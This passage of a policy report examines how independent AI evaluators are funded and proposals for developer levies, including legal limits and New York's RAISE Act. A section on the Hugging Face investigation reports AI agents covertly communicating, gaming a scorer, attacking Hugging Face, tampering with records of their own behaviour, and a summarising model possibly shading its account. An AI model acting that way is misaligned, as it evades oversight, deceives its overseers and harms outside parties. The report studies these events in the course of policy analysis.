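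The Court has also limited compulsory payments for speech that the payer doesn't have to distribute. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), it held that the state bar could spend lawyers' compulsory dues on regulating the profession and improving legal services, but not on unrelated political causes such as gun control. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom grower that wanted to tell customers its own mushrooms were better challenged a federal charge on growers that paid mainly for advertising mushrooms in general. The Court ruled for the grower because advertising was the main purpose of the scheme rather than a minor part of wider regulation. In 1997, it had upheld a similar charge on California fruit growers, whose marketing the government already regulated in detail.

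In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court barred compulsory union fees for government employees, even when the money paid for negotiating their contracts. It required the state to show a compelling interest that it could not serve by significantly less restrictive means. The Court has not decided whether a levy on companies must pass such a demanding test.

Governments can avoid these limits when they speak for themselves. Some cattle producers objected to a compulsory charge of $1 a head that helped fund advertising, including the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner". In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Court upheld the charge because federal officials controlled the advertising and could reject any word of it. Under this ruling, people can be required to fund government speech they disagree with, even through a charge on one industry.

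The Court has also allowed compulsory fees to support private speakers with opposing views. Students at the University of Wisconsin objected to paying an activity fee that helped fund political groups they disliked. In *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), the Court upheld the fee on condition that the university distributed the money without favouring any viewpoint.

### Three possible charges on AI developers

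No court appears to have ruled on a levy on AI developers. The legally safest levy would probably fund a state office that reviews developers' safety reports and investigates incidents, much as New York plans to do with its assessment. If the office cost $20 million a year and the developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, each would pay 0.02% of its revenue. State employees would write the office's reports, so even harsh criticism of a developer would almost certainly count as government speech.

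The main legal risks to a levy would come from other areas of law. Under Proposition 26, which California voters passed in 2010, most new state charges are taxes that need a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature. The measure exempts charges that cover the reasonable cost of licensing, inspections and audits, so a levy limited to that work would be easier to defend in California. The US Constitution also requires states to tax only their fair share of interstate business. No court has decided how much one state may charge for overseeing a model that a company trains elsewhere and sells nationwide.

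A charge that paid licensed private evaluators would be somewhat riskier. The money would mainly pay for testing, as an inspection fee does, so developers would have a weaker free-speech argument than the mushroom growers had. But the agency should decide what happens after a bad result. If an evaluator's failing grade automatically blocked a model's release, the developer could cite the 1936 coal ruling, especially if the evaluator had a financial interest in a competitor.

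The government could claim the evaluators' reports as its own speech if officials approved every word, as they could with the beef advertising. That would make the levy easier to defend in court but the evaluators less independent of the government. No court has decided whether an evaluator that writes its own report under a public licence speaks for the government, or whether a developer can refuse to fund published criticism of its own models.

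A grant to a private group that campaigns against the developers would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Suppose a legislature taxed developers to support a named group that wanted to ban larger models. The money would pay mostly for political speech that officials did not control, and the legislature would have favoured one side of the argument. Developers could also point to less restrictive options, such as general taxes or a public advocate. Pennsylvania already collects money from utilities to fund a consumer advocate that argues against them, but that advocate is a state office, not a private group.

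The same group's funding would be easier to defend in court if it were compensation for evidence given in a regulatory proceeding, on terms open to every viewpoint. Powell's remark and the Wisconsin case support this, although the Court has not extended its ruling on student fees to an industry levy. Even California's substantial contribution test could face a challenge, because it normally rewards groups whose arguments the regulator at least partly adopts. The state would answer that it pays for useful work rather than for agreement, and could cite CPUC awards to groups that lost.

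## How independent AI evaluators have been paid, 2023 to 2026

Independent AI evaluators have so far been funded by donations, government budgets or fees from the developers they test, rather than by a levy. Many also use developers' models free of charge. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, refuses developers' money. But when it investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in 2026, it used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI gave it, and OpenAI could limit what METR examined and published.

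### METR's donors and its rule on developers' money

METR is a US non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers could lose control of them. It took its current name in December 2023, as it left the research centre where it started. METR's *Updates* reports that the organisation raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR's donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies but does use "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and developers normally charge for each one.

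METR's *Why donate?* says that the organisation can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Employee gifts of the kind METR now rules out made up 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025.

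Barnes also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and it created a practical problem too. In March 2026 a METR researcher accidentally exposed a key to one of its accounts, and attackers used $600,000 worth of credits before anyone stopped them. METR explained that it had no natural ceiling on spending because it wasn't paying for the tokens, according to The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens*. METR probably relies on free computing for much of its ordinary work, since it could overlook use on that scale.

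### Other evaluators

Epoch AI, a research group that builds AI benchmarks and tracks the industry, also depends on donors. Epoch AI's *Our funding* itemises gifts of $70,000 or more. The largest come from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and include about $26 million in 2026. METR's public list names donors but not amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on any one of them.

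Epoch has also worked for a developer, OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch's contract kept it from revealing this until OpenAI announced a new model in December 2024 and advertised the model's FrontierMath score. Mathematicians who had written problems for the set complained that they hadn't known. People judging the score needed to know about the payment, even though it did not show that the score was wrong.

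Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive their users, began in 2023 with donations, including a grant from Open Philanthropy. Irregular, a security company, has raised venture capital and sells testing to developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic are also paid for by the developer.

Taxes fund the two best-known government AI evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, started as the US AI Safety Institute.

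| Organisation | Source of money | A published amount |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, with a small government contract | About $71 million in commitments, six months to August 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Mainly donations | $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, October 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Donations at its start | About $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, 2023 |
| Irregular | Sales to developers and venture capital | $80 million from investors, 2025 |
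| UK AI Security Institute | Taxes | £100 million for the original taskforce, 2023 |
| CAISI | Taxes | Up to $10 million for its predecessor, 2024 |

These amounts cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the organisations by size. But they suggest that a private evaluator with willing donors can raise more than Congress first set aside for the federal evaluator.

### The AI Safety Fund

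Developers have also pooled money voluntarily. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, helped create the AI Safety Fund. Three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also contributed. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as more than $10 million. The fund pays for independent research on reducing the risks of frontier models, including research that helps outsiders test them.

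An earlier version of the Forum's page said a separate organisation, Meridian Prime, administered the fund independently. The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has run the fund directly since. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) calls the Forum an "industry-supported non-profit". The developers' association therefore now manages money meant for independent research on their products. The arrangement under Meridian was closer to a true pooled fund, but the companies could still choose whether to give more.

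The fund has awarded two rounds of grants and announced its latest recipients in December 2025. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The full $10 million is about a seventh of what METR raised in half a year, so expanding the fund would require much more money as well as a new administrator.

### The Hugging Face investigation

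In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

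OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine what had happened. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their analysis was 91 pages long and the report OpenAI released the same day was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

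METR took no fee but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. It disclosed this in a footnote on the report's opening page and again in its description of methods. The work needed so much computing because the team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people could not read them all in six days, so the team had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them.

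Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, discussed the credits alongside California's plan to certify private verifiers, under a subheading that said the credits had paid for the inquiry. That slightly overstates their role, since they paid for computing, while METR says donations fund its work in general. METR could also have afforded the bill, which was about 0.6% of the commitments it had just raised, but working at the same rate all year would cost about $24 million, a third of those commitments.

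### Whether the credits gave OpenAI influence

Nothing in the report suggests that METR softened a finding in return for credits. METR could not keep the credits as profit, and it published an embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents, including their attempts to tamper with records of their own behaviour. The credits may have affected METR's methods more than its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team warned that Sol's choice of anecdotes might make the agents look better than they were, and said they could not rule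 out deliberate deception by Sol.

Credits for one company's models encourage an evaluator to use those models. Cash would have left METR freer to use another company's model as a check, although OpenAI might not have allowed a competitor's model to process its confidential transcripts. The report doesn't say whether the team had that option.

OpenAI provided some things the team could not have bought. It raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute by the last visit, and supplied a version of Sol without the filters that normally block work on hacking. OpenAI also controlled the transcripts. The team could not run the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI said it had barred its own researchers from using that model too.

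OpenAI had more obvious influence over what the investigation covered. It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI added one of them, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. The team also could not study how training had produced the behaviour, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

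OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The team's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts in the public one. As protection, METR put a statement at the front of the report that OpenAI had cut nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text noted a cut. METR had published a similar statement with its earlier study of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Such a statement lets an evaluator warn readers about important cuts without revealing the confidential information, as long as the developer can't edit the warning.

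OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts. When the team's drafts pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI responded by inviting the team back twice and providing a much larger set.

But the team also admitted that concerns about future access had influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR relies on strong relationships with companies and did not want to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after the next incident. The team stood by its main conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence that METR depends on developers, and that dependence would be just as strong if METR had paid for every token.

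Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. Commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could refuse access next time or stop providing free tokens. The same reader praised the team's work and wanted developers to grant the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Another pointed to the two return visits. The report is good evidence about the questions it answered, but OpenAI controlled the scope, so the lack of findings on other questions shouldn't reassure anyone.

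### Access without payment

A second case is METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports, which explain why the company thinks the danger from its models is low. METR has access to nonpublic material for these reviews. METR (2026) found in May that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. METR published its original review, an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, and an explanation of how the two differed.

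Anthropic omitted some weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its August report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, explains that the company wanted to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. The commentary describes the omission as reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

METR published reviews of two sections of the August report. The first, on 20 October, covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and the second, on 5 November, covered automated research. In March METR had also reported that one of its employees found several new vulnerabilities during a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, according to the blog commentary.

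Someone with only the public report could not have run that test, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators confidential access. The critical review in May is also evidence against the idea that METR flatters companies that give it access. But readers can't examine the weaknesses that Anthropic left out of the public report, and Anthropic could refuse METR the same access next time.

Most developers would probably refuse to give evaluators access without confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use code names for it. The levels also apply to information about METR's funding and its relationships with developers. Such rules make it harder for outsiders to check how an evaluator handles its conflicts of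 interest.

An evaluator also needs people inside the company who will talk to it. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke with the Hugging Face team in some depth. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details.

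OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers said in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

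The public evidence doesn't show who was right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets, even to an evaluator it invited in. But employees who can't tell which conversations are safe will probably say less, so an evaluator can lose information even if the company never refuses a request. OpenAI did not end all work with METR over the Hugging Face report. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The test found several new vulnerabilities, though much of the work may have been done before the firings.

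The dispute also shows how small the field is. In 2025 Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research. Within about a year, both had moved from an evaluator to a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a cooling-off period for this kind of move.

### Donations and public budgets as alternatives

Donors could replace the free credits fairly easily. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing, which would cover about nine days of work at the Hugging Face investigation's rate of spending. Such a grant lets an evaluator choose its models and notice what it spends.

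But some donors have ties to developers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and he supplies much of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of METR's supporters, recommends for grants. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, also invested in Anthropic. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Jane Street stood to gain $35 billion from its Anthropic shares. METR's donors from Jane Street gave as individuals, but some of them may share in the firm's profits.

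A donor with shares in Anthropic could gain if an evaluator treated Anthropic gently or OpenAI harshly. There is no evidence that any of these donors has asked for either, and METR has criticised both companies. Many of the donors also supported AI safety work before the shares were worth so much. But a ban on gifts from developers' employees does little about investors, who may have far more money at stake. An evaluator with many donors can more easily survive losing one, and outsiders could judge whether it would if it published donation amounts, as Epoch does.

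Tax money has no such link to a developer's share price, but politicians control it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the US institute its present name and put more weight on supporting American innovation. An evaluator that depends on one government can lose its budget or its mission after an election. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, says auditors should be free of political as well as commercial influence. It calls for urgent work on making them less dependent on the companies they audit.

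Funding from donations or taxes does not give an evaluator a right of access to a developer's models or records. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US institute test their models, and the UK institute also began with voluntary access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In the Hugging Face case, an evaluator with enough money could have paid for its own tokens, but it would still have needed OpenAI's permission to read any transcripts.

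## Proposals for a common fund paid by AI developers

With a common fund, developers would still pay for tests of their models but would no longer choose the testers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed such a fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* and suggested a rate. Later proposals would put the fund under government oversight or make payment compulsory.

### The AI Assessment Fund

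Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would collect 0.05% of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, mainly data centres and chips. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would bring in the founding members and provide the initial funding, for example by expanding its small AI Safety Fund.

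Koivula and Tlaie took inspiration from the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that now certify cars and medical devices. After a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boiler owners had good reason to want honest inspections, because an explosion would wreck their own premises. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people outside the company, so a developer has less reason to pay for an assessment that might find problems. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also wanted liability laws that would make developers pay for harm, and cheaper insurance for companies that undergo credible assessments.

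Assessors would need good security of their own and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems. They would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period, and they could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie wanted penalties for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund can do little to a member except expel it.

### What 0.05% would raise

Koivula and Tlaie put top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion. At 0.05% of that spending, a company would pay between $9.5 million and $50 million. They compared this to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company.

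Spending has since risen well beyond that range. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives five companies' plans for 2026:

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | Up to $205 billion | $102.5 million |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85.0 million |
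| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $72.5 million |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Up to $88 billion | $44.0 million |
| Total | Up to $828 billion | $414.0 million |

The $414 million is an upper limit, because the spending includes Amazon's warehouses and the computers that the companies rent to customers. If a quarter of the spending counted as general-purpose AI development, the five would pay about $104 million. The table omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models. They rent much of their computing, so part of its cost appears in the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft.

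The full $414 million would be about 40 times the size of the AI Safety Fund and about 1,000 times the value of the computing METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. At $1.30 to the pound, it would also be nearly five times the £66 million a year that the UK AI Security Institute has, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The British government's fund for new ways of checking AI systems is worth £11 million in total, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026).

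Permanent teams inside developers look much more expensive. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest a combined average of at least $400 million a year. Some of that will presumably build up Accenture's evaluation business, so the figure probably overstates the cost of evaluating one developer. Even so, a $414 million fund probably couldn't support a similar arrangement at every leading company.

The value of extra money also depends on what an evaluator wants to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, number of queries and access to a model's internal workings. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in catching a developer that passed off the answer to one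 question as the answer to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, access to the first internal layer was crucial, while extra queries and computing helped modestly.

The auditing networks had at most 200,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results don't show how large a real evaluator's budget should be. They suggest that a well-funded evaluator could check for some kinds of bias without a developer's full cooperation, but would struggle to catch a developer manipulating the evidence.

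### Payment in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published six months after Koivula and Tlaie's article, did not recommend a particular way to pay auditors. It argued that banning pay that depends on an audit's findings would not be enough, and called for progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to payment by the audited company.

The paper's alternatives included payment by insurers, by business customers, from a pool run by a regulator, or through an industry levy. According to the paper, even a small levy could greatly expand the field, but there was too little evidence to choose among these options. It singled out insurers and regulators because both benefit from accurate estimates of risk. However, insurers care mainly about the losses they have agreed to cover, and some have begun to exclude harm from AI.

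In other industries, the usual warning sign is one client supplying 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. If all its clients paid the same amount, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and 11 to keep each below 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggested that AI might need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers. A common fund would remove direct payments from developers to evaluators, but some evaluators might then get nearly all their income from the fund. If they had a dispute with the fund's managers, they could have no other source of income to turn to.

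The cost of auditing also depends on how much confidence the public wants. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. The second requires more confidential information and covers the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the second level as the goal for the most advanced developers, so a levy that covered only today's tests would probably be too small.

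Developers have instead moved towards hiring their own auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### A clearinghouse and a compulsory fund

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would have someone other than the developer assign evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors and match them with developers that opt in and pay a fee. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, argue that recent Supreme Court rulings, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have weakened independent agencies, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors.

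An opt-in scheme has to give developers a reason to join. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggested protecting developers from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models if they accept oversight by a government-authorised private body. That could attract members, but people harmed by such misuse would lose a way to claim compensation from the developer. Ball would also let several private bodies compete, which could encourage developers to look for the most lenient one, though he proposed safeguards against this.

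*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fund that AI developers would be required to pay into. The fund would pay independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies approved to assess AI. The government or another official body would decide which organizations qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work.

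An IVO would bid for an assignment by submitting a plan. The administrator would first check each bidder's expertise, security and staffing, then compare prices only among bidders that met the standard. If several qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The IVO would receive payment as it completed agreed stages, regardless of its conclusions, and the administrator would not see the findings.

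This would remove the client's choice, as the lottery did in Gujarat. The plan would also reserve money for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on several institutions that do not yet exist. Building them could take years.

### How to divide the bill

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, together have to raise $60 million a year. Alder has revenue of $70 billion and capital spending of $96 billion. Birch has revenue of $20 billion but capital spending of $4 billion, because it rents its computers. Cedar has revenue of $10 billion and capital spending of $20 billion. Alder does 50% of the group's training computation, Birch 40% and Cedar 10%. An assessor gives Alder a risk score of 4, Birch 5 and Cedar 1.

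| Basis of the levy | Alder pays | Birch pays | Cedar pays | Left if Alder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Revenue | $42 million | $12 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| Capital spending, at 0.05% | $48 million | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Training computation | $30 million | $24 million | $6 million | $30 million |
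| Assessed risk | $24 million | $30 million | $6 million | $36 million |

**Equal shares** are simple, but cost Cedar 0.2% of its revenue and Alder less than 0.03%.

A levy based on **revenue** would reflect ability to pay and cover developers that rent computers. But a company like Alphabet would have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising revenue, and a developer could train a dangerous model before selling anything.

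A levy on **capital spending** would grow with the industry but collect very little from Birch, the developer with the highest risk score. Capital spending also changes for reasons unrelated to risk. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft had cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside computing capacity was delivered late. At a levy rate of 0.05%, that delay would have cost the fund $2.5 million.

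**Training computation** is closer to the activity that needs checking, but it is hard for outsiders to verify and can quickly become a poor measure. Ball pointed out that rules based on a model's characteristics had missed new reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* noted that reinforcement learning and the computing used to run a model had become more important relative to initial training.

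A levy based on **assessed risk** would charge the most to the developers that probably need the most scrutiny, but it would also give them a financial reason to dispute their scores. If higher scores brought in more money, the fund would have a reason to exaggerate risks, just as the PCAOB would have a reason to exaggerate violations if it kept its fines. Kalkar and colleagues suggest charging according to the expected amount of evaluation work, with a sliding scale for different firms. If the fund set those charges before testing began, the results would not affect that year's bill.

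A mixture would probably work better than any single measure. For example, every frontier developer could pay a minimum charge plus a share based on AI revenue. A developer with no sales would then still pay the minimum, and Birch would contribute through its revenue-based share.

### If the largest developer leaves

Suppose the fund in the example costs $15 million to run, plus $15 million for each developer it evaluates. If contributions depend on capital spending and Alder leaves, costs fall to $45 million but income falls to $12 million. To close the gap, Birch's contribution would have to rise from $2 million to $7.5 million and Cedar's from $10 million to $37.5 million, so Cedar would have good reason to leave too.

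Alder could save $33 million a year by leaving the fund and hiring its own evaluator for $15 million. If all companies paid equal shares, leaving would save it only $5 million. Charging the largest company more is fairer to small ones, but makes the largest more likely to leave a voluntary fund. Even if it stayed, it could threaten to leave unless the fund chose evaluators it liked.

A fund paid for by the real industry would also depend on a few companies. At the 2026 rates, Amazon and Alphabet would pay just over half of the $414 million. The PCAOB, by contrast, collects from thousands of companies, so no single one could do much damage by refusing to pay. Olson's theory suggests that a few large developers could organise a fund, or combine against it, more easily than a large group could.

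Compulsory payment would make it harder for Alder to leave. Kalkar and colleagues also propose collecting the money in advance, keeping a reserve and eventually charging businesses that use AI, which would spread the cost. A few large payers could still lobby for a lower rate or for a different body to run the fund.

A fund could also collect several years' money at once. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust to support its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, for six years. Meta could not take the money back, but the board still relies on further contributions. A permanent endowment would reduce that dependence. At a payout of 4% a year, providing $60 million annually would require an endowment of $1.5 billion. That $1.5 billion is less than Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest over five years.

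### Who controls the fund

Even if a common fund kept any one developer from favouring itself, all of them might prefer a small budget and easy tests. Koivula and Tlaie proposed giving industry a say in the standards for assessors and starting the fund under the Frontier Model Forum. They cited the AI Safety Fund's original outside management as a precedent, but the Forum has since taken over that fund.

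Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice but not govern the fund or vote on assignments. They cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. A public body would approve the AI fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. That would limit the developers' influence but expose the fund to the political pressure that led to cuts at the PCAOB.

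Some of these proposals come from people at organisations that might receive the money. Kalkar and Chowdhury are affiliated with Humane Intelligence, which works on AI evaluation. Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, once led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, which promotes outside audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

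Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, so the two evaluators may be less independent of each other than they appear. He also criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, because its employment checks miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A fund could require evaluators to disclose all of these before assigning them any work.

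The fund would also need the trust of people who disagree about AI's dangers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that supports much AI safety work. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each developer to admit several evaluators with different views and let them publish their disagreements. Using several evaluators would make it harder for one group to control the conclusions, but it would cost more.

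### Antitrust law

A fund organised by competitors could face an antitrust challenge. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. That case does not concern pooled money, but a fund could prompt a similar claim if developers agreed not to release a model until the fund had assessed it. If the fund had too few assessors, every release would take longer, and subscribers could argue that competitors had agreed to restrict supply.

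Handling information could also cause problems. Ball warned that developers risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety research directly, and wanted an intermediary to handle the sharing. *Frontier AI Auditing* noted that an auditor working for several companies could pass information between them. The levy itself could require companies to disclose sensitive figures, such as how much computing they used for training.

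Koivula and Tlaie's independent non-profit would help if it kept these figures confidential and set its own testing schedule. A law requiring payment would help more, because developers would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with one another. The law should also specify who may delay a release.

### Small developers and scarce evaluators

Testing a small developer's model can cost almost as much as testing a large developer's. A fee covering the full cost of each evaluation would therefore favour large companies, as Peltzman suggested drug-safety rules do. The fund could charge small developers less, but they would still need staff to answer evaluators' questions and provide secure access. *Frontier AI Auditing* warned that some start-ups might abandon products for this reason. Exempting companies with little revenue would help most small developers, but the rule would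 need an exception for a small company training a frontier model.

The shortage of evaluators may limit a fund more than its budget does. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full time to evaluate frontier AI safety. If each person cost $500,000 a year, including computing, $414 million would pay for 828 people. At first, much of the extra money might raise salaries or move people between organizations rather than add evaluators.

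Strict rules on conflicts of interest would make the shortage worse, because many experts have worked for developers or own shares in them. If only three groups can test a model for help with biological weapons and two have ties to its developer, a lottery would have only one group to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* would ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors. It also suggests training academics, who already have many of the skills.

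Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for training and new evaluators. Early on, that would be a better use of the money than paying the few existing groups for more work than they can do well. The levy could start at a lower rate and rise as more evaluators qualified.

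## Fees and paid verifiers in AI laws and bills, 2025 to 2026

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will make frontier developers pay for oversight, but the money will go to a state office, not to independent evaluators. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new California law and a bill in Congress rely instead on private verifiers, and both let developers choose and pay their own.

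### New York's charge on developers

Most of the RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers. These are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and register with the state.

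Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges these developers "in pro rata shares" for the full cost of administering the law, including overheads. A developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not define what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and only Alder, Birch and Cedar, the invented developers from the earlier example, have to pay. Equal shares would cost each $2 million. Shares proportional to revenue would cost Alder $4.2 million, Birch $1.2 million and Cedar $600,000. The office can make rules to implement the Act, so the state can probably settle the question without a new law. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, already charges banks and insurers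 for their own supervision.

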